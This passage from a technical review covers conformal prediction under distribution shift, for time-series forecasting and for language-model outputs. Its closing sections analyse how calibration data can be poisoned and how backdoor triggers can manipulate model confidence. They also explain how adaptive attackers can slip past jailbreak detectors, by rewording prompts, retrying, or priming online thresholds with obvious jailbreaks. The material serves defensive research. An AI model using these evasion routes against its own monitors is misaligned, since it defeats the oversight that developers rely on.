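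3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and add up their weights until the sum reaches 1 − α. The error at that point is the distance from the forecast to each end of the interval.

With ρ = 0.99 and a long history, the weights in the second step add up to about 100 before the division, so the method relies on roughly the last hundred errors. With a 90% target, a ρ of 0.9 or less always gives an infinite interval, because the finite errors never reach 90% of the weight.

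The coverage of this method is at least

1 − α − Σ w_i · d(R, Rⁱ),

where w_i is the weight of case i after the division, R is the list of all the errors, including the new one, and Rⁱ is the same list after the new case and case i have swapped places. The distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

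The bound makes no assumption about the data. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases leaves their distribution unchanged, so every distance is 0 and the weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage. The distances depend only on the forecaster's errors, so a change in the weather that left those errors unchanged would not weaken the guarantee.

Barber and colleagues apply the bound to two kinds of distribution change, assuming independent cases. If the distribution drifts by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), or 2 percentage points when ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001. If the distribution changed suddenly k steps ago and has been steady since, the loss is at most ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, this limit is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. Lowering ρ to 0.95 reduces the limit to 5 points after only 60 steps, but the method then relies on about 20 errors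 and its intervals become erratic.

A user can't calculate the bound for a real series, because the distances are unknown. Barber and colleagues argue that rough knowledge, such as knowing that the series drifts slowly, is enough to choose sensible weights. The user has to fix the weights in advance.

The tests of the method used linear regression, ρ = 0.99 and a 90% coverage target. One test used two and a half years of readings of the electricity transferred between two Australian states. The table gives coverage as a percentage, with the average interval width in brackets. Widths are comparable only within a column. In the last row, the regression itself also gave more weight to recent data.

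| Method | Simulated breaks | Simulated drift | Electricity | Electricity, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 83.5 (5.99) | 83.8 (3.73) | 85.2 (0.565) | 89.9 (0.639) |
| Weighted errors | 88.4 (6.83) | 88.8 (4.29) | 89.0 (0.606) | 90.8 (0.652) |
| Weighted errors and regression | 90.6 (4.13) | 90.7 (3.45) | 89.3 (0.527) | 90.8 (0.663) |

Shuffling the electricity readings restored the unweighted method's coverage, so their order had caused the shortfall. Weighting only the errors widened the intervals, but weighting the regression as well improved the forecasts, which made the intervals narrower than the unweighted ones in all three unshuffled tests. Updating the forecaster is therefore at least as important as correcting its intervals.

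Older data can be more relevant than recent data. A heatwave, for example, may resemble one from two years ago more than last week's weather. Stocker and colleagues describe HopCPT, which uses a neural network to find similar past situations and gives the forecast errors from them more weight. These weights depend on the data, so the bound for fixed weights does not directly apply.

### Refreshing the errors

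EnbPI, which Xu and Xie introduced in 2021, replaces old errors with new ones. It also avoids setting data aside for calibration:

1. Train a number of models, such as 25, each on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the cases.
2. For each past case, average the predictions of the models that did not train on it (about nine of the 25) and record the error.
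3. For a new case, average the predictions of all the models. The interval extends on either side by the 1 − α quantile of the recorded errors.
4. When a batch of true values arrives, add the new errors and discard the same number of the oldest.

EnbPI's guarantee is approximate and requires a stationary series in which the influence of past values fades, although discarding old errors also helps in practice when the series changes. Its main drawbacks are that it trains many models and gives every interval in a batch the same width. SPCI, which Xu and Xie introduced two years later, uses recent errors to predict the likely size of the next one. Its intervals can therefore widen when a volatile period begins, which suits it to series with clustered volatility.

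### Adjusting the target after every step

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the target instead of the errors. At each step t, their method builds the interval with a working error rate α(t) in place of α. When the true value arrives, it updates the working rate:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size that the user chooses. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the rate slightly.

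With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate α(t) by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row take α(t) to 0.055, 0.010 and −0.035. When α(t) is at or below zero, the method outputs an infinite interval, which cannot miss. Each step then counts as a hit and raises α(t), so the interval stays infinite for eight steps in total.

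The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

number of misses = αT + (α(1) − α(T + 1)) / γ.

The working rate can't go below −γ, because an infinite interval always hits and pushes it back up. It can't go above 1 + γ either, because above 1 the interval is empty, which always misses and pushes it back down. The last term therefore stays bounded however long the series runs, and the share of misses differs from α by at most

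(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT).

With α(1) = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this limit is 19/T, or 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.019 after 1,000. The limit at 100 steps is very loose, since it allows a miss rate of up to 29%. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, points out that a tighter limit applies to having too many misses, which is usually the greater worry. The miss rate can exceed α by at most (α + γ)/(γT), or 3/T in the example, so there can be no more than 13 misses in the first 100 steps and 103 in the first 1,000.

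This argument doesn't depend on how the data arise, so it would hold even if an opponent chose every value after seeing the interval. However, the method needs the true value after each step, and the user has to choose γ. Lowering γ makes the intervals steadier, but they react more slowly and the guarantee takes longer to tighten. With γ = 0.005, the two-sided limit after 1,000 steps is 0.18, about ten times as large as with γ = 0.05. AgACI avoids the choice by running several values of γ at once and giving more weight to those that have worked well recently.

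Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani extended the idea in 2023 with a technique from engineering, PID control, which thermostats and cruise controls also use. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, gives a version that adjusts the width q directly:

new q = old q + η(err − α) + r(Σ(err − α)) + ê.

The term with η adjusts the interval after each hit or miss, as the original method does. The next term depends on the running total of hits and misses, so it also corrects intervals that have missed slightly too often over, say, fifty steps. The function r keeps this correction within limits. The last term, ê, is a forecast of the coming error. If forecasts are always worse on Fridays, it can widen the interval on Friday morning, before a miss occurs.

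### What a long-run average can hide

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. Even a trivial method that outputs every possible value 90% of the time and nothing otherwise would satisfy a 90% coverage guarantee of this kind.

Adaptive conformal inference can also fail for a while after a quiet period. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, forty hits in a row raise the working rate from 0.1 to 0.3, which lowers the target coverage to 70%. If the series then changes abruptly, the method can miss seven times in a row before the interval becomes infinite. Fang limits the number of misses in any stretch of k steps to αk + (1 + γ(1 + α))/γ, which allows 30 misses in a 90-day winter. A good average over the year would be of little use to a power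 company whose intervals failed on a third of winter days.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) uses a method called DtACI to bound the errors over shorter periods. The corresponding bound in Gibbs and Candès's earlier paper assumed that the user knew the size of the shift, that the data followed a particular kind of random process, and that the forecaster was never retrained. They concede that none of these assumptions is realistic. The newer bound drops all three, but turning it into a statement about coverage requires a further one, that coverage changes smoothly with the working rate.

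Fang shows that, without an assumption about how the series can change, no method that issues finite intervals can guarantee that the chance of a miss stays below α at every step. The forecaster has to issue each interval before the true value appears. For any finite interval, the series could change at that moment so that the next value almost certainly lands far outside, and the earlier data would look exactly the same.

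### Guarantees at any stopping time

Fang therefore controls an average, but a more demanding one than Gibbs and Candès do. Fang's guarantee concerns the true probability of a miss at each step, which can be high even when no miss occurs, while theirs concerns the misses that happened. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the average of these probabilities since monitoring began stays below α at every step.

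A guarantee that holds at every step matters to anyone who watches a forecast as it runs. A hospital that monitors heart rhythms, for example, acts when something in the data prompts it to, and a guarantee for a single time fixed in advance may not hold at a moment chosen this way.

To see how the method works, let S(t) be the number of misses so far. The original update is the same as

α(t + 1) = α + γ(αt − S(t)).

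Fang replaces S(t) with a larger number, made up of S(t), a margin for chance and a fixed buffer for the next miss. The method behaves as if it had already missed more often than it has. At the start this allows no misses, so the intervals are infinite. In Fang's main simulation, with a 95% target, the formula makes at least the first 309 intervals infinite, which is about ten months of daily data.

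The simulation ran for 10,000 steps, with abrupt changes after steps 4,000 and 7,000, and Fang repeated it 500 times. Because the data were artificial, Fang could calculate the true chance of a miss at each step. The table shows the highest average chance of a miss that each method reached, taking the median across the 500 runs. The target was 5%. The last column gives the share of intervals that were infinite before the first change, between the two changes, and after the second.

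| Method | Highest average since the start | Highest average over the last 500 steps | Infinite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, recalibrated on the last 1,000 errors | 7.9% | 27.9% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 5.9% | 7.5% | 0, 2%, 2% |
| Fang, average since the start | 3.9% | – | 16%, 3%, 3% |
| Fang, last 500 steps | – | 0.1% | 96%, 96%, 96% |

The split conformal row shows how an average can hide a bad stretch. The average miss rate since the start never rose above 7.9% in a typical run, but the chance of a miss averaged 27.9% over the worst 500 steps. Adaptive conformal inference kept the worst stretch to 7.5%, and its intervals were at most 12% wider at the median than split conformal prediction's in any of the three periods.

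When Fang's own method was applied to the average since the start, its finite intervals after the waiting period were only 2% to 7% wider than those of adaptive conformal inference. When it was applied to a fixed window of 500 steps, it met the target by giving no useful prediction 96% of the time. Fang concludes that a meaningful guarantee of this kind is impossible for a fixed window unless monitoring has a set end date, and recommends windows that lengthen as the series goes on.

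### A simulated break

Stocker and colleagues compared the main repairs on simulated series of 900 values. They trained a simple forecaster on the first 300 values, calibrated it on the next 300 and tested it on the last 300. The forecaster did not change after training, so any adaptation had to come from the conformal method. Three of the four series were stationary, and one of those three had clustered volatility. In the fourth, the average jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the first test value. They ran each simulation 50 times with a coverage target of 90%.

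| Method | Three stationary series | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | close to 90% | about 84% |
| Blocks of two or three values | below 90% in all three | 81–84% |
| Only the last 50 calibration errors | close to 90% | 81% |
| Weights that decline with age | close to 90% | close to 90% |
| EnbPI | close to 90%, widest intervals | close to 90% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | close to 90% | close to 90% |

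Block methods treat short runs of consecutive values as the exchangeable units, which should preserve the dependence within each run. Their failure on stationary series is surprising, because in theory they should achieve approximate coverage there. Stocker and colleagues suggest that block size may need more careful tuning. They recommend plain split conformal prediction for stable data because it did well on all three stationary series and needs very little computation.

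Split conformal prediction and the 50-error window failed after the break because both used only errors from before it, which gave no information about what came next. By the article's description, the declining weights also applied only to errors from before the break, and no reweighting of those errors could have shown that the average was about to jump. The success of the declining weights is therefore unexplained, unless the program also took in new errors during the test.

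It is also hard to believe that adaptive conformal inference worked with every step size, as reported, including γ = 0.001. At 84% coverage, 300 steps would include 48 misses, which would lower the working rate only from 0.1 to 0.082. With normally distributed errors, that would raise coverage by about two percentage points, not six. The simulation is good evidence that ordinary split conformal prediction fails after a break, but its ranking of the repairs needs an independent check.

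### Forecasting several steps ahead

Multi-step split conformal prediction sets a separate error threshold for each number of steps ahead, because errors usually grow the further ahead a model forecasts. For a shop that needs twelve monthly forecasts to order stock for the coming year, a single threshold would make the prediction intervals too wide for January and too narrow for December. The method calculates each threshold from past errors at the same number of steps ahead, and adds new errors as each month's data arrive.

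An adaptive method can only score a twelve-month-ahead forecast after a year has passed, so it may keep issuing bad intervals for months after a break in the series. Errors at long horizons are also correlated, because forecasts made in January and February for the following year span most of the same months. AcMCP (Wang and Hyndman, 2024) extends the PID method to multi-step forecasts and uses this correlation to predict the next error.

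If the twelve months were independent, separate 90% intervals would cover all of them only 28% of the time. One remedy is to divide the permitted 10% miss rate by twelve, which raises each month's target to about 99.2%. Under the usual ranking rule, finite intervals then require at least 119 calibration errors for each month, or about ten years of forecasts from a single monthly series. A company with many similar series can use those instead, treating each whole series as one exchangeable case. Sabashvili calls this approach Global-CP.

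Sabashvili tested eight methods on more than 3,000 real series of monthly sales, from restaurants, fashion, electronics and entertainment in several countries. All of them used ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its own past values and errors, to forecast twelve months ahead. With a 90% target, the results were:

- Multi-step split conformal prediction, adaptive conformal inference, AcMCP and Global-CP reached the target. So did ARIMA's own intervals, which assume that errors follow a bell curve.
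- EnbPI, SPCI and the conformal method built into a popular forecasting library fell short, SPCI by the most.

Sabashvili also compared the methods by Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value. Lower scores are better. At a 90% target, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end of the interval, so an interval 10 units wide that misses by 1 unit scores 30. Multi-step split conformal prediction, ARIMA's own intervals and adaptive conformal inference did best, with no significant difference between them. On a larger collection of series, they finished in that order.

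This ranking is weak evidence of how much better the winner is, because with enough series even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. ARIMA's own intervals came second without any conformal correction, so a company with similar data might gain little from adding one. Global-CP scored poorly partly because it is designed to cover the whole year at once, which requires wider intervals than covering each month separately.

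EnbPI reached its target in the simulations of Stocker and colleagues but missed it in Sabashvili's sales test. The sales test required forecasts up to a year ahead, whereas the simulations involved predicting one step at a time. Sabashvili also left every method on its default settings and took the ARIMA forecasts from two different software libraries, depending on the method. The failure therefore shows only that EnbPI can't be relied on without tuning for this kind of task.

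### Pretrained forecasters and language models

A user can also apply these methods to a pretrained forecasting model, which has learned from many other series and can predict a new one without further training. In split conformal prediction, the user can then use the whole history for calibration. With 120 months of data, for example, an ordinary model might train on 60 and leave 60 for calibration. If the errors were exchangeable, calibrating on all 120 would reduce the standard deviation of coverage from 3.8 to 2.7 percentage points.

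The calibration data must still not appear in the model's training data. If the developer trained the model on all the data it could find, that data probably includes public time series. The safest calibration data are therefore values recorded after training ended.

Some developers adapt a language model to forecasting, but researchers disagree about whether the language model contributes anything. A fair test would calibrate the same forecaster with and without the language model in the same way, then compare interval widths or Winkler scores. Comparing coverage isn't enough, because even a useless forecaster can reach the coverage target. The test should also include a simple baseline such as ARIMA, which did well on the sales data and takes far less computation.

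## Coverage guarantees under changed data and under attack

Coverage can fall because the questions have changed since calibration, or because an attacker has tampered with the input, the calibration data or the model's confidence. A developer may not notice, since people who ask a chatbot a question rarely tell it the right answer afterwards. A forecasting method can correct its intervals because the true value is soon known.

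### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects and up to ten options per question. They allowed prediction sets to miss the right answer 28% of the time, because in its weakest subject the model failed to produce the right answer to about 27% of the questions even in 50 attempts. When they calibrated on psychology, the miss rate exceeded 28% in most of the other subjects and reached 83% in mathematics.

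The score in this test depended on how often the model repeated an answer. If the model gives the right answer most of the time in one subject, calibrating on that subject sets a high threshold. In a harder subject, its answers vary more, and the right one may appear too rarely to meet that threshold.

Wang and colleagues also saw miss rates above the limit when they calibrated and tested on the same subject. They attribute this to unusual questions, but chance is a better explanation. With 250 questions for calibration and 250 for testing, a 10% miss rate has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, and three of the four miss rates they report are within 0.2 points of 10%.

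### Giving similar questions more weight

A developer can give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024), did this for text generation, choosing the weights by a rule of thumb. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, learn the weights from a batch of new questions, whose answers they don't need:

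1. An embedding model turns each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A classifier learns to tell the calibration questions from the new ones. If it gives a calibration question a probability p of being new, and the two groups are equally large, that question's weight is p/(1 − p). A question with p = 0.75 gets a weight of 3, and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.25.
3. The method sorts the calibration scores and adds up their weights to find the threshold, as Barber and colleagues do for time series. It treats the new question's score as infinite and gives it the largest weight of any calibration question.

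The third step avoids a problem with earlier weighting methods, which gave the infinite score the new question's own weight. If the new subject is very different, this weight is much larger than all the others, so every set contains every option.

Lin and colleagues also use the weights to measure how much useful calibration data remains, expressed as an effective number of questions, (Σw)²/Σw². Their bounds imply that, with a 90% target, the method must output every option if this number is below 9 and always has a finite threshold if it is above 81.

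Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 MMLU subjects, with six options per question. Under ordinary split conformal prediction, every model fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model. It didn't simply enlarge every set equally, since it helped most where the shortfall was worst and changed little where coverage was already adequate. They describe the increase in set size as modest. But they compared their method mainly with ordinary conformal prediction at the same coverage target, so it is unclear how much of the gain the ordinary method could have achieved with a higher target.

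The proof subtracts a term for how differently the scores behave in the two subjects, and nobody can calculate that term without the new answers. Two algebra questions can be close in meaning but very different in difficulty. Weighting also can't help if the right answers have changed, for example because doctors have revised a guideline since calibration.

### Refusing questions that don't fit

SConU instead refuses questions on which the model is unusually uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answers and computes

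p = (1 + number of calibration questions at least as uncertain) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of calibration questions. It refuses the new question if p is at or below a cut-off. With 99 calibration questions and a cut-off of 0.1, it refuses if at most nine of them were as uncertain as the new one.

After calibration on psychology, this lowered the miss rate in mathematics from 83% to 15%. Some other combinations of subjects still exceeded the limit, but a stricter version corrected them by counting only calibration questions whose prediction sets contained the right answer. The sets did not have to grow. Before the refusals, they averaged fewer than one answer in the other subjects because many were empty. Afterwards, every remaining set contained exactly one answer, and most miss rates were zero.

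Wang and colleagues set the cut-off equal to the permitted miss rate, so at 28% the test can leave up to 28% of questions unanswered even when the data has not changed, and it will leave more unanswered in a harder subject. The 15% figure therefore applies only to the mathematics questions on which the model was fairly certain.

Passing the test doesn't show that a question fits the calibration set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same uncertainty even if the model gets one right and the other wrong.

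Coverage can also change when the questions stay the same. Developers often quantise a model (store its weights with less precision to save memory) or change its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested 12 such configurations on eight models and four benchmarks. They found that calibrating and testing with the same settings can substantially overstate the coverage users will get after a change, by amounts that vary between models and datasets, so developers should recalibrate when they change these settings.

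### Small changes to the input

Much of the work on robust conformal prediction assumes that the attacker can move a numerical input, such as an image, by a distance of at most ε. Gendler and colleagues introduced randomly smoothed conformal prediction for this threat. It averages the nonconformity score S over many copies of the input with random noise of standard deviation σ. Yan and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), give the new score as

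S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + noise, y)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a number between 0 and 1 into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Moving the input by ε can change S̃ by at most ε/σ. The method therefore calibrates on unaltered data to get a threshold τ, then raises it to τ + ε/σ. If the true answer scored at most τ before the attack, it scores at most τ + ε/σ afterwards and stays in the set.

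The sets can grow quickly. Suppose S is 1 minus the model's probability, and the original threshold admits answers with an average probability of at least 20%. The raised threshold admits answers down to 9% if ε is half of σ, about 3% if ε equals σ, and 0.2% if ε is twice σ. More noise reduces this growth but makes the input harder for the model to recognise. *COLEP* (2024) applies the same kind of bound directly to a model's probabilities. With ε at half of σ, an average probability of 50% could move to between 31% and 69%.

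A program can only estimate the average from a limited number of noisy copies, and the original proof did not allow for the estimation error. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that Yan and colleagues found the formal guarantee invalid. Their corrected method, RSCP+, restores the guarantee by raising the threshold further and lowering the scores of new cases, but it often outputs every possible answer, which tells the user nothing. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* replaces the noise with verifiers, programs that calculate how far a neural network's output can move over all permitted inputs.

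None of these bounds covers an attacker who can rewrite a prompt completely. Like the guarantees of certified filters, they hold only when the size of the change is limited, and a jailbreak in new words may be far from the original request.

### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who can't alter the model may still be able to alter its calibration examples, especially if the developer collects them from users. With 99 scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest. Suppose the attacker replaces five of the nine scores above it with very low ones. The 90th smallest score in the new list is the 85th smallest of the original scores, so coverage falls from 90% to 85%. In general, replacing m high scores in this way gives coverage of

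(k − m) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration cases and k is the usual position of the threshold. With 999 calibration cases, the attacker would have to replace 50 to get the same result. A larger calibration set therefore raises the number of examples needed, unlike the larger training sets in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues.

The attacker can also make the sets too large to be useful. If the attacker replaces ten of the 99 scores with extremely high ones, the 90th smallest score is a planted one, so the method outputs almost every answer.

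A developer who assumes that at most five scores are false can set the threshold at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The threshold is then no lower than the original 90th score even after the attack, so coverage is at least 90%. Without an attack, coverage is 95% and the sets are larger than necessary. If ten scores might be false, no finite threshold is safe. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) builds on a theorem by Zargarbashi and colleagues for a different form of poisoning, in which the attacker makes bounded changes to the calibration inputs.

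### Manipulated confidence

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) by planting a backdoor that makes a model much less certain when a multiple-choice question contains a trigger.

A trigger that changes the model's probabilities can break coverage without making the model less accurate. Suppose the prediction set includes every option with a probability of at least 40%, and the trigger lowers the right answer from 90% to 28%, with 24% for each of the other three options. The right answer is still the model's first choice, but the prediction set is empty. If the threshold were 20%, the set would contain all four options. An attacker could also use the trigger to overload the people who handle a system's uncertain cases.

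An attacker may be able to reduce coverage without access to training. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies systems in which a language model sees other models' answers before giving its own. When the other models all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. On questions where the model had low confidence, it fell from 87% to 47%, while the average a monitor would see was still 76%. Weighting by similarity does not help here, because the questions are the same and only the model's response to them has changed.

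### Conformal thresholds for detectors

The ranking argument can also set the threshold for a jailbreak detector. The developer runs the detector on n harmless prompts and gives each new prompt x the value

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1),

where a high score means that a prompt looks suspicious. The system blocks x if p(x) is at most α. With 99 calibration prompts and α = 0.05, it blocks a prompt if at most four of them looked as suspicious.

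The method wrongly blocks at most a share α of harmless prompts, on average, under three premises:

1. The developer fixes the detector before calibrating it.
2. The calibration prompts are harmless, and nobody has tampered with them.
3. Future harmless prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

The limit on false alarms does not depend on any assumption about jailbreaks, so a new jailbreak cannot invalidate it. To do that, an attacker would have to poison the calibration data or change what harmless users send.

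Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of threshold on e-mail in *ConformalGuard*. They used 2,000 legitimate messages for calibration and set a 1% limit on false alarms. The table gives the percentages of legitimate messages flagged and of phishing or spam caught. The ordinary threshold came from a separate validation set.

| Model | Ordinary: false alarms | Ordinary: caught | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: caught |
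|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8 | 99.6 | 0.6 | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 93.8 | 0.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 88.7 | 0.1 | 56.4 |

Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. Many messages therefore tied, which left few possible thresholds. For GPT-4o, the first threshold that met the limit missed almost half of the unwanted mail. Averaging three answers per message gave finer scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms.

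The 4.0% for Claude is weak evidence that conformal prediction works better. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate messages, so a threshold that flagged at most 1% of them should not flag 4% of similar messages. The ordinary method may have mishandled ties. Bista and colleagues point out that conformal calibration only selects a threshold and does not make the detector better at telling messages apart.

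### When harmless traffic changes

Bista and colleagues note that the limit on false alarms rises from α to α + d if the distribution of harmless inputs shifts by a total variation distance of d. When they calibrated BERT on one e-mail collection and tested it on another, it flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages, twice the limit.

The problem is worse for jailbreak detectors, because developers often calibrate them on tidy prompts written for research. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) used 200 examples from a curated collection to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, the MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The table shows the results for a linear probe on the models' activations, as percentages, with detection rates averaged over 12 families of known attacks.

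| Model | False alarms on user prompts, curated calibration | Attacks detected, curated calibration | Attacks detected, calibration on user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4 | 76.5 | 40.3 |

Calibrating on user prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% or less, but the probe then missed many more attacks. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average. The tests used small models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

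Some near-total failures also did not show up in the averages. With Llama 3 and calibration on user prompts, MTK caught only 0.2% of one family of suffix attacks, although its AUROC for that family was 0.918. Most of these attacks scored as more suspicious than most harmless prompts, but not more suspicious than the top 5% of harmless prompts. With Llama 2, a small change in the threshold raised the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and the detection rate for the same family from 11% to 100%.

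### Why missed attacks have no matching limit

A developer could instead calibrate on known jailbreaks and choose a threshold that misses at most 5% of them. The first two premises can still hold, but the third would have to be that future jailbreaks are exchangeable with the collected ones. An adaptive attacker can make this false by rewording a prompt until the detector misses it, and the calibration data contain no information about the prompt the attacker will find.

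The limit would be weak even against attackers who never adapt, because they can retry. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts.

Robust methods allow new attacks to differ from the collected ones by a limited amount. They assume that new attacks start out like the collected ones and that the attacker then makes a change of size at most ε. This shifts the detector's smoothed score by at most ε/σ, where σ is the scale of the smoothing noise. Lowering the blocking threshold by ε/σ preserves the limit on missed attacks but blocks more harmless prompts. The guarantee covers only attackers who stay within ε, and an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt has no reason to do so.

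Online methods do not assume exchangeability. The guarantee of adaptive conformal inference holds even against an opponent who chooses every input, but the method has to learn after each step whether it was wrong, and attackers won't report the attacks that succeed. Attackers could also exploit the updates. The threshold loosens a little each time the detector catches an attack, so an attacker could send a run of obvious jailbreaks before the one meant to get through.

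In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) set the more modest goal of detecting when a stream of attacks no longer resembles any known method. Their detector, Persist-3, compares each prompt's internal representation with calibration examples from every known method and computes a p-value for each method. It then averages each method's −log p over the last ten prompts. This average is about 1 for the method the attacker is using and higher for the others. If the lowest average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, the detector raises an alarm, and the system sends every later prompt for stricter review.

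Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen attack methods, and a version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either one to an existing jailbreak detector increased the share of originally successful attacks that were flagged by 7 to 10 percentage points. The bound on false alarms assumes that prompts in each stretch of the stream are independent draws from one unchanging method. An attacker who revises each prompt after reading the last reply violates this assumption. Persist-3 also needs 12 prompts from a new method before its decision depends on that method alone, so it can't be relied on to stop a jailbreak that works on the first try.
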